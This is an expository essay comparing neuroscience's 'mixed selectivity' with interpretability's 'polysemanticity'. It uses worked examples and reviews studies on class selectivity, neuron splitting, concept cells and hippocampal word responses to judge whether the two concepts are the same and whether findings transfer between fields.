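Four stimuli combine two shapes, square and triangle, with two colours, red and blue. A pure code has one cell for each shape and one for each colour. A red square activates two cells, and changing its colour turns one cell off and another on, so the two patterns are √2 apart. A mixed code has one cell for each combination. Any two stimuli are again √2 apart, but each activates only one cell, which uses half the energy. If the mixed code uses as much energy as the pure one, the distance grows from √2 to 2, and random fluctuations are less likely to turn one stimulus's pattern into another's.

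In general, suppose that stimuli have K features with n values each, and that each cell responds to one combination of O feature values. The squared distance between the closest patterns, divided by the energy, is 2O/K. It rises steadily as cells combine more features, but so does the number of cells. For six features with ten values each, Johnston and colleagues' formulas give:

| Features each cell combines | Cells required | Squared distance per unit of energy |
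|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

Johnston and colleagues report that mixed codes often produce orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure codes with the same number of spikes. Complete mixing therefore saves energy on spikes, but it requires a huge population of neurons, which use energy even when silent. Combining only two or three features gives some of the benefit with far fewer neurons to maintain.

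With a pure code, noise is most likely to cause an error in just one feature, such as mistaking a red square for a blue square. When each cell combines all the features, the responses to any two stimuli are equally far apart, so a red square is as likely to be mistaken for a blue triangle as for a blue square. These errors are worse than the pure code's if a nearly correct answer has some value.

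Other researchers describe nonlinear mixing as fragile. Rigotti's team argue that strongly nonlinear cells are more sensitive to variation unrelated to the task, and Kaufman and colleagues note that nonlinear mixing can either increase or reduce the effect of noise. The claims of robustness and fragility can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of noise. Johnston and colleagues add independent noise to each cell after it has combined the features. Rigotti's team consider irrelevant signals that the cell combines with the features, which can change how it responds to its other inputs.

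### Generalization and separating stimuli

Nonlinear mixing can make it harder for a decoder to generalize to new situations. For example, a decoder could be trained, with the light always off, to detect the tone from the cell with rates of 5, 15, 15 and 5. The cell then fires at 5 without the tone and 15 with it, so a threshold of 10 works perfectly. When the light is on, the cell fires at 15 without the tone and 5 with it, so the decoder is wrong every time. In a population of linear mixed cells, the tone changes each cell's rate by the same amount whether the light is on or off. A decoder that ignores the direction in which the light shifts the population's activity therefore works in both situations, provided the tone's effect doesn't lie entirely along that direction.

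A population could have both advantages to some degree if it combined large linear effects with small interactions. A decoder trained with the light off would then mostly work with the light on, and a readout could still compute XOR. But the smaller the interaction, the more heavily the readout has to weight it. If the nonlinear cell in the table had an interaction of 2 instead of 20, its weight would have to be ten times larger, which would also make its noise ten times larger.

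The brain may instead use different representations at different stages. In the number-comparison task, prefrontal activity at first represented the numbers and their order in detail. Later, it represented the decision, "same" or "different", in a few dimensions that did not depend on which numbers the animal had seen, and a decoder trained on some pairs also worked on new ones. As another way to limit the drawback of mixing, Tye and colleagues suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables a circuit mixes at a given time, since no circuit has enough cells for every possible mixture.

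Mixing can also make it hard to separate several things that are present at once. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2015), Orhan and Ma analyse stimulus mixing, in which a cell's response to several objects is a linear or nonlinear combination of its responses to each object alone. They find that some common forms of mixing severely impair decoding of the individual objects, usually more than even a large reduction in response strength does.

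A small invented example shows how this can happen even with linear mixing. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two objects, and suppose two cells respond with

r₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.4s₂ and r₂ = 0.4s₁ + 0.6s₂

Without noise, s₁ is exactly 3r₁ − 2r₂. But if each rate has independent noise of size σ, the noise in this estimate is √(3² + 2²) × σ, or about 3.6σ. A cell that responded only to the first object would give an estimate with noise of σ, or 2σ if its response were half as strong.

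Johnston and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because in both cases the effect of noise depends on the distance between patterns of activity. Their nonlinear code moves the patterns for different stimuli further apart for the same energy, whereas the two cells here bring them closer together. If one object becomes stronger by 1 and the other weaker by 1, each cell's rate changes by only 0.2, so noise can easily hide the difference.

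## Whether polysemanticity and mixed selectivity are the same concept

Several papers on artificial networks treat "mixed selectivity" as the neuroscientific term for polysemanticity, usually in a footnote or a passing clause and without an argument. Black and colleagues do this in a footnote and in their review of earlier work, both times citing Fusi and colleagues' *Why neurons mix*, which is about neurons that respond to diverse combinations of task-relevant variables. That description doesn't require the variables to be unrelated, so the citation doesn't establish whether the two concepts are the same.

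Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, go further and give mixed selectivity the definition of polysemanticity. They write, of both artificial networks and brains, that many neurons "exhibit mixed selectivity, i.e., they represent multiple unrelated features". Plettscher makes the strongest claim, in a later bachelor's thesis advised by Klindt. He writes that mixed selectivity, low class selectivity (a weak preference for one class of input over the others) and polysemanticity are the same concept, and he uses the terms interchangeably. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* has both "polysemanticity" and "mixed selectivity" in its full title, but its abstract uses only "polysemanticity".

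He and colleagues discuss polysemanticity and mixed selectivity under one heading but call mixed selectivity only "a similar notion". Shi and colleagues say the two concepts are not the same and advise against treating every neuron with several responses as an example of the same phenomenon.

The terms have a lot in common. Neuroscientists apply "mixed selectivity" to artificial networks as well as brains. According to Tye and colleagues, the units of artificial networks have it almost unavoidably, because each unit sums signals from many others and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Both terms also usually describe single neurons, so whether they apply depends on how a population's activity lines up with the neuron axes. Rotating the directions for cats and cars by 45 degrees gave two polysemantic neurons without bringing the directions any closer together. The same rotation turns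 two purely selective cells into two cells with linear mixed selectivity, and Tye and colleagues point out that a linear readout can do exactly as much with either pair.

### The argument for identity

Plettscher comes closest to giving an argument. He takes from neuroscience the idea of neurons that respond to several task-relevant variables, adds that such variables are "also known as features", and derives a definition of polysemanticity from this. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

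1. A task variable is a feature.
2. Responding to a task variable means being significantly affected by it.
3. Being significantly affected by several features is polysemanticity.
4. So a neuron with mixed selectivity is polysemantic, and a polysemantic neuron has mixed selectivity.

The second half of the conclusion follows only if every feature is also a task variable, which these premises don't establish. Every feature is a task variable in Plettscher's experiments, because he defines features as task-relevant properties of the data and generates the data from a list of them, but this is not obviously true of photographs or text.

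### Task variables and features

*Zoom In* defines a feature as a function that assigns one number to each input. The brightness of a light fits this definition, but colour fits it poorly because red, green and blue have no natural order, so each colour needs its own yes-or-no feature. Splitting a variable this way can increase the number of features, while merging values of different variables into one feature, such as "red square", can reduce it.

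Shi and colleagues also object that in the population coding studies they discuss, every task variable has a value on every trial, whereas in toy models of superposition most features are absent from most inputs. Part of this difference is only in how absence is described, since an absent feature can be given the value zero. Plettscher's feature vectors do this, with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature in every input. Similarly, a task variable for a tone has a value even when the tone is off.

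The rest of the difference is in how often features occur. In a balanced experiment with 400 trials, a tone is on in 200 trials, and a tone and a light are on together in 100. If each were instead present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the tone would be on in about 4 of 400 inputs, and probably no input would have both. Suppose the tone raises a cell's rate by 5 spikes per second, and the rate has a standard deviation of 8 from trial to trial. The standard error of the estimated effect is 0.8 spikes per second in the balanced experiment, which makes the effect obvious, but about 4 with the rare tone, which makes it easy to miss.

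Rarity also affects how much it matters whether a cell adds the effects of tone and light or combines them nonlinearly. The distinction matters a great deal if they occur together on a quarter of trials, but much less if they occur together once in 10,000 inputs, which may be why papers on polysemanticity seldom address it. But rarity doesn't change whether the cell depends on both, which is all the broad definition of mixed selectivity requires.

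A more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose the list of external variables. Tye and colleagues say that a cell can't be classified until this choice is made, and that a different choice will generally change the classification. They accept that their praise neuron can be described either as mixed for written and spoken praise or as pure for praise in general. "Mixed" is therefore short for "mixed with respect to these variables".

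Interpretability researchers usually want "polysemantic" to mean more than this. Black and colleagues ask how to carve a network "at the joints", which assumes that some descriptions fit the network better than others. Suppose a neuron seems to respond to two unrelated things, but someone discovers a single pattern that explains all its responses and that later layers use as a unit. Calling the neuron polysemantic would then have been a mistake. The claim that a cell's rate depends on colour and shape could still be true after a similar discovery, because it is only about colour and shape.

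In practice, both fields still rely on lists that people supply. For example, Klindt and colleagues adopt what they call a pragmatic definition of "feature", based on what people can discern. Even so, a claim about the network's own features isn't equivalent to a claim about a chosen list, because the first can be false when the second is true.

Klindt and colleagues' measure of interpretability can classify neurons very differently from the distinction between pure and mixed selectivity. They take the five images in a dataset that most activate a neuron and average the similarity between them, so a neuron with several unrelated features should score low. They compare three measures of similarity: average colour, visual structure as judged by a trained network, and class label. A neuron that responded to anything red would have pure selectivity for colour, and its top images would be similar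 in colour but could have five different labels. A neuron that fired only for red squares would have nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, but its top images would be nearly identical, so it would look highly interpretable.

The fields also differ in how many factors or concepts they expect to find in a population of neurons. He and colleagues note that neuroscientists usually assume a population's activity has fewer underlying factors than neurons, while researchers who use sparse autoencoders look for more concepts than neurons. They add that neuroscientists could relax this assumption, so the difference seems to be one of habit rather than definition.

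### Responding and being affected

The premise about responding is the easiest to defend. Neuroscientists typically fit a regression and test which coefficients differ from zero, whether positive or negative. This matches the influence criterion, which counts decreases in activation as well as increases, but not the activation criterion. By the regression test, a car neuron that fur suppresses has mixed selectivity for car parts and fur, but a search for strongly activating images would not find the fur.

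The regression can also include products of variables, which reveal cells that respond to a combination of two variables without any average preference for either. Such a cell also meets the influence criterion for both variables, since the criterion only requires a variable to have a large effect in at least one situation.

However, "significantly" means different things in the two fields. Plettscher's criterion requires an effect to exceed a chosen size, whereas an effect in a brain recording has to be large compared with the noise. Most trained artificial networks always give the same activation for the same input, so even a tiny effect can be detected with certainty. Blue sky changed the activation of the invented car neuron by only 0.05, but comparing two inputs is enough to detect the change. If researchers applied the neuroscientific test unchanged to an artificial network, nearly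 every neuron would count as having mixed selectivity, because few weights are exactly zero. The premise seems acceptable if both fields require a minimum effect size.

### The missing word "unrelated"

The premise that defines polysemanticity omits the word "unrelated", which most published definitions include. Plettscher begins with Marshall and Kirchner's definition, which refers to several *unrelated* features, but three sentences later he describes polysemanticity as a neuron "representing multiple features" and immediately compares it with mixed selectivity. The comparison would look much less natural if he had kept "unrelated". Black and colleagues have a similar problem, because they distinguish polysemantic neurons from multifaceted ones, which respond to many types of feature whether or not these are related. By their own definitions, "multifaceted" would be a closer match for mixed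 selectivity in the broad sense.

Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity might overlap when the variables are statistically independent. Tye and colleagues require this independence for mixed selectivity. In Scherlis and colleagues' clear case of polysemanticity, the features are independent and also don't interact in the process that generates the data. A cell that responded to two such variables would have mixed selectivity and would also be polysemantic by most standards.

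Experimenters can easily make variables independent. Pairing each of two reward sizes equally often with each of two probabilities makes size and probability independent, although both determine how much the reward is worth. An experimenter could likewise show artificial pictures with every combination of wheels and car windows equally often. A car detector that added up the evidence from both would then have linear mixed selectivity, but hardly anyone would call it polysemantic.

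The condition that features don't interact excludes many of the tasks neuroscientists use. Tye and colleagues describe a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later comes across both fruits. The smell shows which fruit is safe, so the mouse should eat only the fruit that matches. Smell and fruit can be independent, but neither alone determines what the mouse should do. If the correct action counts as part of the data, the two variables interact. Neuroscientists often choose such tasks because a linear readout can't solve them without nonlinear mixing. The most studied cases of mixed selectivity therefore involve variables that together determine the correct action, whereas the clearest cases of polysemanticity involve unrelated features.

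Plettscher's formal definitions require the features in a complete description of the data to be *linearly* independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requirement is too weak to help, because wheels and windows could appear together in 99% of car photographs and still meet it.

### Objections that concern superposition

Shi and colleagues also argue that the two phenomena have different benefits. Mixed selectivity is supposed to increase the dimension of a population's activity across task conditions. They compare this benefit with the number of features that a decoder can recover from a layer of fixed width.

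The decoders differ too. Orhan and Ma found that mixing makes individual stimuli harder to recover with unbiased estimators, which are right on average, and with the best linear estimators. Toy models of superposition instead use a ReLU, often with a negative bias, to remove small amounts of interference. This decoder belongs to neither class. The mixing Orhan and Ma analyse also uses weights that are never negative, while feature directions in the toy models can have negative entries.

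These are good reasons to check a theorem's assumptions before applying it from one literature to the other. They are weaker reasons to think that polysemanticity and mixed selectivity are different concepts, because they contrast mixed selectivity with superposition, and neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Researchers in two fields could also study the same property for different benefits. Shi and colleagues draw a more relevant contrast between responding to several unrelated properties and responding to combinations of task variables. This contrast matters only if some neurons fit one description but not the other.

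### Test neurons

The table classifies eight neurons, most of them invented. "Polysemantic" means representing several unrelated features, and "mixed selectivity" means depending on two or more task variables.

| Neuron | Polysemantic? | Mixed selectivity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to cats and to cars, with one object per picture | Yes | No, pure | Cats and cars are unrelated, but they are two values of one variable, object identity |
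| Fires only for red squares | No, if "red square" is one feature | Yes, nonlinear | It needs a particular colour and a particular shape together |
| Adds the separate effects of a tone and a light | Yes | Yes, linear | The variables are independent and unrelated |
| Adds the evidence from wheels and car windows | No | Yes, linear, if the experimenter varies them independently | The features are related because both are parts of cars |
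| Responds to the word "bank" in any sense | Only if each sense is a feature | No, pure | The response depends on which word it is, not on its sense |
| Fires when a fruit matches an earlier smell | No, if "match" is one feature | Yes, nonlinear | Neither the smell nor the fruit predicts the response alone |
| Responds to one actress and nobody else | No | Disputed | She can count as one value or as a combination of several |
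| Responds to red, and has been tested only on colour | Undecided | Undecided | It might also respond to shape, sound or anything else |

The cat-or-car neuron is a counterexample to the claim that every polysemantic neuron has mixed selectivity. Replacing object identity with two yes-or-no variables, "contains a cat" and "contains a car", gives the neuron mixed selectivity if the variables are independent, as they can be when pictures can contain both. But if half the pictures show one cat and the other half show one car, each variable determines the other, so they aren't independent and the neuron doesn't meet Tye and colleagues' definition.

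Whether a neuron for "bank" is polysemantic depends on whether one counts words or meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* cites earlier findings that language models' representations of words in context cluster by word before they cluster by sense. This suggests that the word is a natural variable for describing such models, and that a purely selective neuron can look polysemantic when it is described using a list of concepts.

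He et al. introduce polysemanticity by contrasting it with the hypothetical grandmother neuron. Taylor and Xu count the same kind of neuron, in their example one that responds to an actress, as nonlinearly mixed, since it might need the combination of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired". On Taylor and Xu's definition, then, the standard opposite of a polysemantic neuron has mixed selectivity.

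Testing a neuron on one variable can show that it is polysemantic without settling whether its selectivity is mixed. For example, if the variable is object identity and the neuron responds to both cats and cars, it is polysemantic. A later experiment that also varied something else, such as the task, might show that its selectivity is mixed.

### "And" versus "or"

Treating "red square" as a single feature is easier to justify than treating "cat or car" as one. Everything that activates the red-square neuron is both red and square, while the inputs that activate the cat-or-car neuron need not share anything that other objects lack. More generally, polysemantic neurons respond to *alternatives*, whereas a neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity may require a *conjunction*.

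The same neuron can change from one to the other if its threshold changes. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(red + square − b), where "red" and "square" are each 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common:

| b | Neither | Red only | Square only | Red square | Interaction | Share of activation from red squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
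| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 85% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

When b is 0, the neuron responds to anything red and anything square, and its mixing is linear. As b increases, more of its activation comes from red squares, so it becomes more specific to that conjunction. The interaction also grows, which makes its mixing more nonlinear. In this example, the neuron becomes less polysemantic as its mixing becomes more nonlinear, which counts against equating polysemanticity with nonlinear mixed selectivity.

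By contrast, a neuron that fired for red circles and blue squares, but not for blue circles or red squares, would have an interaction and would also respond to two alternatives with little in common. Taylor and Xu describe prefrontal cells in monkeys that respond to seemingly random combinations of objects and tasks. Equating polysemanticity with mixed selectivity is most plausible for cells like these, because no simple conjunction describes all their responses. But that depends on the particular combinations, and an interaction alone isn't enough.

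### Which definitions make the equation true

The next table uses the broad definition of mixed selectivity, under which a neuron qualifies if its response depends on two variables in any way. It also assumes that researchers count colour and shape separately and use the same threshold for effects in both fields.

| "Polysemantic" means representing | Task variables | Does mixed selectivity imply polysemanticity? | Does polysemanticity imply mixed selectivity? |
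|---|---|---|---|
| Several features | One yes-or-no variable per feature | Yes | Yes |
| Several features | Can have many values | Yes | No: cat-or-car neuron |
| Several unrelated features | One yes-or-no variable per feature | No: wheels and windows | Yes |
| Several unrelated features | Can have many values | No: wheels and windows | No: cat-or-car neuron |

Plettscher's experiments fit the top row, where polysemanticity and mixed selectivity each imply the other. This is true almost by definition, because the features and the variables come from the same list and the word "unrelated" has been dropped from the definition of polysemanticity. Black and colleagues include "unrelated" in their definition, and neuroscientists routinely use variables with many values, so Black and colleagues' footnote belongs in the bottom row, where neither concept implies the other.

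Other definitions separate the two concepts further. If only nonlinear mixing counts as mixed selectivity, a neuron that adds the effects of a tone and a light is polysemantic but doesn't have mixed selectivity. If the variables have to be independent, a neuron that responds to two mutually exclusive features may not have mixed selectivity, even when each feature is its own variable. And if "red square" counts as one feature while colour and shape remain the variables, a neuron that responds only to red squares has mixed selectivity but isn't polysemantic, even in the loose sense of representing several features.

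He and colleagues' phrase, "a similar notion", therefore seems about right. Many neurons fit both descriptions, but finding that a neuron has mixed selectivity does not show that its features are unrelated, and finding that it is polysemantic does not show that it depends on more than one variable.

### An obstacle and a resource

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes polysemantic neurons as an obstacle to interpreting networks. Bereska and Gavves explain that these neurons don't each correspond to one feature, as they would if neurons were the basic units of representation. Neuroscientists more often describe mixed selectivity as a resource, because nonlinear mixing can raise the dimension of a population's activity and so let a simple readout perform more tasks.

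These views are compatible because an interpretability researcher wants to know what one neuron's activity means, while a downstream circuit receives the activity of many neurons at once. Suppose a cell fires when either a tone or a light is on, but not when both are, and that each is on in half of the trials, independently of the other. Whether or not the cell fires, the probability that the tone is on is 50%, so a researcher who looks only at this cell learns nothing about the tone. But a circuit that has to respond when exactly one of the two stimuli is on needs input only from this cell. If the circuit also receives input from a cell that responds only to the tone, it can determine whether the light is on as well.

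Neuroscientists also recognise drawbacks of mixing, and interpretability researchers see possible benefits. In summarising Fusi and colleagues, Plettscher notes that a mixed cell's activity can only be interpreted alongside that of other neurons. Tye and colleagues recall that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge", and they acknowledge that pure selectivity has advantages, such as less crosstalk between signals and easier decoding. In interpretability, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* calls for research on the trade-off between performance and polysemanticity, which suggests that removing polysemanticity might make networks perform worse. Similarly, He and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers learn from neuroscientists' work on the benefits of mixed selectivity.

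Mixing can both help and hurt the same network. Shi and colleagues point out that it can raise the dimension of activity while making individual stimuli harder to recover. They also mention a suggestion by Orhan and Ma that mixing may suit tasks that require some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves. This is an interpretation that Orhan and Ma did not derive, but it fits the cell that fires for exactly one of two stimuli. That cell is useful for telling whether exactly one stimulus is present, but it can't detect the tone on its own.

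The benefits and the difficulties also don't always come from the same neurons. Linear mixing makes single neurons harder to read without raising the dimension. It can also use more energy, since Tye and colleagues note that purely selective cells use less when activity can't be negative. Suppose two pure cells each have a rate of 0 or 1, depending on one of two variables, and all four combinations are equally common. The sum of their squared rates averages 1. Rotating the activity by 45 degrees makes both cells linear mixed, but one rate then has to be shifted upwards to avoid negative values, and the average rises to 1.5. The red-square neuron, by contrast, adds a dimension to a population of pure cells and is easy to interpret.

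The two literatures also tend to consider opposite problems. Reaching the maximum dimension with V yes-or-no variables takes up to 2ⱽ neurons, one for each combination, so 20 variables could require about a million. Tye and colleagues point out that a circuit needs far fewer if it only has to mix the variables relevant to the current task. For two tasks that use ten variables each, the number is 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048, which is still far more than the number of variables. Superposition, by contrast, is most useful when features outnumber dimensions. Extra neurons would let a circuit mix its variables in more ways, but they would also remove one of the main reasons for unrelated features to share a neuron.

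## Whether findings about one carry over to the other

Someone who treats polysemanticity and mixed selectivity as one concept can apply findings about either one to the other. Plettscher does this when he argues that polysemanticity can improve a network's performance. Part of his evidence comes from experiments on class selectivity, which is how much more a neuron responds to its preferred class of input than to other classes. Because he equates low class selectivity with polysemanticity, he describes networks with less selective neurons as more polysemantic. But the experimenters didn't measure how many features any neuron represented.

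### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, experimented on image classifiers. For each channel, they averaged the activation over all positions in an image and then over all images of a class. From these averages they calculated a class selectivity index:

SI = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the channel's average activation for its preferred class, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A channel that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 1 if the channel responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them.

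Earlier researchers had mostly removed selective neurons from trained networks and measured the damage. This can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed what training rewards. Training normally minimises a classification loss, and they made it minimise

classification loss − α × (average SI)

A negative α lowers class selectivity, and a positive α raises it. The final layer was left out because its neurons have to be class selective.

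| Network and dataset | Change in average class selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Fell by a factor of about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Fell by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | Fell by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1% |

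Raising class selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest increase tested significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and a large one (α = 5) reduced it to about 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums of neurons and found that the penalty had made these less selective too. If the network had only rotated its class information away from the neuron axes, some weighted sums would have stayed as selective as before, so the penalty must have changed what the layers represented.

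*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a follow-up, tested the networks on altered images. Lower class selectivity helped with natural corruptions such as noise and blur. ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17%, and accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption. But lower selectivity made networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which use the slope of the loss to find the small changes to an image that do the most damage. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to neurons in the less selective networks reacting more consistently to small changes, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

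The effect also ran the other way. Training a network on adversarial images raised its class selectivity, and training it with AugMix, a method for improving robustness, lowered it. Leavitt and Morcos hesitate to generalise beyond image classifiers of this type.

An earlier version, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), states in its abstract that mean class selectivity "predicts vulnerability to naturalistic corruptions". Plettscher repeats this almost word for word, then writes that higher levels of *polysemanticity* reduced vulnerability. The second claim depends on low class selectivity and polysemanticity occurring together.

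### Low class selectivity without polysemanticity

Polysemanticity and mixed selectivity often don't occur in the same neuron. Suppose a classifier has to sort pictures into ten equally common classes, six kinds of animal and four of vehicle. The table lists five invented neurons, each either silent or active at a fixed level. The last column treats class and colour as the task variables.

| What the neuron responds to | Class selectivity index | Polysemantic? | Mixed selectivity? |
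|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | No | No |
| Red cats only | 1 | No, if "red cat" is one feature | Yes, nonlinear |
| Cats and cars | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Animals of any kind | 0.29 | No | No |
| Anything red, if red is equally common in every class | 0 | No | No |

The neurons for animals and for red have the lowest class selectivity, but neither is polysemantic or has mixed selectivity. The animal neuron depends only on class but responds to many classes. The red neuron depends only on color, so its average response is the same for every class. The red-cat neuron has the highest possible class selectivity and is the only one with mixed selectivity.

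The mismatch grows with the number of classes. A neuron that is equally active for k of N classes and silent for the rest has an index of

(N − k) / (N + k − 2)

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a neuron that responded equally to exactly two of them would have a class selectivity of 0.99. A penalty on class selectivity would be almost the same for this neuron as for one that responded to a single class. By the same formula, ResNet18's original average of 0.35 corresponds to a neuron that responds equally to about 97 classes, and the average of 0.22 at its best accuracy corresponds to about 128. These numbers are only a rough guide because real channels have graded responses, but they suggest that the experiment compared neurons that respond to many classes with neurons that respond to even more, rather than neurons with one feature and neurons with several.

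Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that a channel with a little information about many classes gets a low index. Such a channel might respond to dozens of unrelated classes or to a property that many classes share, such as fur. The penalty could have produced more polysemantic neurons, more neurons for shared properties, or some of each. Neurons for shared properties would naturally explain the gain in accuracy, since a network that relies on them has less need to learn each class separately. Someone would have to examine the channels' features before and after the penalty to find out which neurons it produced.

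In their follow-up, Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with lower class selectivity had higher-dimensional activity in their early layers. Nonlinear mixed selectivity also raises dimension, which is why neuroscientists value it, but the finding doesn't show that the neurons mixed variables any more than before. Leavitt and Morcos measured dimension by counting how many directions account for 95% of the variation in activity across images, and that number can rise without nonlinear mixing. For example, two neurons that both respond to redness vary along one direction. If one of them switches to responding to size, they vary along two, although each still responds to only one variable.

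### Splitting neurons to reduce polysemanticity

The neuron-splitting experiments mentioned earlier give more direct evidence on polysemanticity, and they suggest the opposite. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas. One formula has 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four, called clauses, and its answer is "yes" if all four inputs in at least one clause are "yes". They count each clause as a feature. A network with eight neurons learned some clauses clearly but entangled others.

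They then split each neuron in two, gave each half a different set of 16 inputs, and trained the network further. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy reached 78.7% with further training but no splitting, 88.7% with random splits, and 99.4% with splits that kept the inputs of a clause together. According to the abstract, random splits "approximate" the gains of informed ones, but in this example they achieved only about half of those gains.

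The reason may be that random splitting removes nearly all the collisions between clauses but also scatters many of the features. Two clauses can collide in a neuron only if it receives all eight of their inputs, and Kong and colleagues estimate that splitting every neuron in two reduces the expected number of such collisions by a factor of about 2⁷, or 128. But the four inputs of a given clause land in the same half only about 10% of the time, so if all eight neurons split independently, there is only about a 57% chance that at least one keeps the clause together. This loss should be smaller in a network with more neurons, where each clause has more chances to stay intact.

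Splitting also gives the network more neurons to compute with, and the comparison with unsplit networks can't fully separate this benefit from that of fewer collisions. The metrics that improved, such as Scherlis and colleagues' capacity, measure overlap between features. They concern superposition more than the number of features per neuron, though a neuron that receives inputs from only half of the clauses can't detect the other half.

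If low class selectivity and polysemanticity were the same thing, Leavitt and Morcos would have shown that more polysemanticity can raise accuracy, and Kong and colleagues would have shown that less can. The results still wouldn't strictly conflict. Leavitt and Morcos kept the number of neurons fixed, and letting features share neurons may be the best use of a limited number. Kong and colleagues added neurons, which makes sharing less necessary.

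However, the apparent conflict mostly comes from treating two different measurements as one. Kong and colleagues' formula has only two classes of input, those with the answer "yes" and those with the answer "no". A neuron that fires for one clause and a neuron that fires for three separate clauses are both silent on every "no" input, so both have a class selectivity of 1. The index therefore can't detect the kind of polysemanticity that the splits reduced.

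Nor can we restate the result in terms of mixed selectivity. A neuron that fires only when all four inputs of a clause are on responds to a combination of four variables, so it has nonlinear mixed selectivity for them. The network can't do without such neurons. Suppose every neuron responded to only one input, and consider four patterns from the first two clauses, with all other inputs off:

| Inputs on in clause 1 | Inputs on in clause 2 | Correct answer |
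|---|---|---|
| All four | None | Yes |
| None | All four | Yes |
| First two | First two | No |
| Last two | Last two | No |

Each of the eight inputs is on in exactly one of the "yes" patterns and exactly one of the "no" patterns. As with XOR, any weighted sum of the neurons' activations therefore has the same total over the two "yes" patterns as over the two "no" patterns, so no threshold can separate them. In this task, less polysemanticity improved accuracy, but the network still needed nonlinear mixing. Someone who substituted one term for the other would wrongly conclude that the network needed less mixing.

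Another method of splitting suggests that lower polysemanticity doesn't improve performance by itself. *DUNE* (2026) replaces a polysemantic neuron with one subunit for each of its concepts. If some concepts clearly rely on an incoming connection more than others do, only their subunits receive its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally. The method aims to leave the network's behaviour unchanged. To the extent that it succeeds, the network becomes easier to interpret, but its accuracy stays the same. Kong and colleagues' gains came after further training, during which the network could use the extra neurons to learn clauses it had previously confused.

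### Concept cells

Concept cells are the usual candidates for monosemantic neurons in the human brain. They respond to one person, place or thing across different pictures and words. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and others reported a neuron in a patient's medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. It responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people, animals or buildings. Another neuron responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Since a name and a face look nothing alike, this neuron seemed to respond to the person rather than to any visual feature.

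Some neurons of this kind respond to more than one thing. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* shows a hippocampal neuron that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen. Nielsen starred in the film *Airplane!*, and anyone who has seen it may associate him with aeroplanes, so the neuron's responses may be related even though it looks polysemantic. According to the review, such associations can form within hours. If experimenters repeatedly pair a picture that activates a neuron with one that doesn't, the neuron can start to respond to both.

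"Unrelated" is harder to judge here than it is for dogs and cats, because two things with unrelated dictionary meanings can be linked in one patient's memory. A researcher who knew nothing about the film would call the neuron polysemantic, while one who knew the patient's history could reasonably say it represents a single remembered association. Measuring the distance between word meanings can't detect such private associations.

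### Words in the human hippocampus

A study from May 2026 applies both terms to the same neurons. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) summarises a preprint the two wrote with a larger team. Fifteen patients with electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their epileptic seizures listened to 47 minutes of stories (7,346 words). The team recorded 498 neurons and analysed their responses to nouns.

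Yan and Hayden sorted the population's response patterns into 13 modules. For each module, they compared the average distance in meaning between the words that activated it most with the distance between randomly chosen words. The words were significantly closer together than chance in one module, no different from chance in eight, and significantly further apart in four. They conclude that the neurons are polysemantic, and suggest that spreading a neuron's preferred words far apart in meaning may reduce confusion, since words with very different meanings rarely occur together.

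The eight modules at chance are weak evidence, because a module with no preference for any meaning would also have random-looking top words. The four dispersed modules are more informative, since noise alone shouldn't make the top words more dispersed than chance. But each module is a weighting of the whole population, and polysemanticity is a property of single neurons, so the team also examined each neuron's highest-ranked nouns, from the top 10 to the top 100. Yan and Hayden report that these too tended to be more dispersed than chance.

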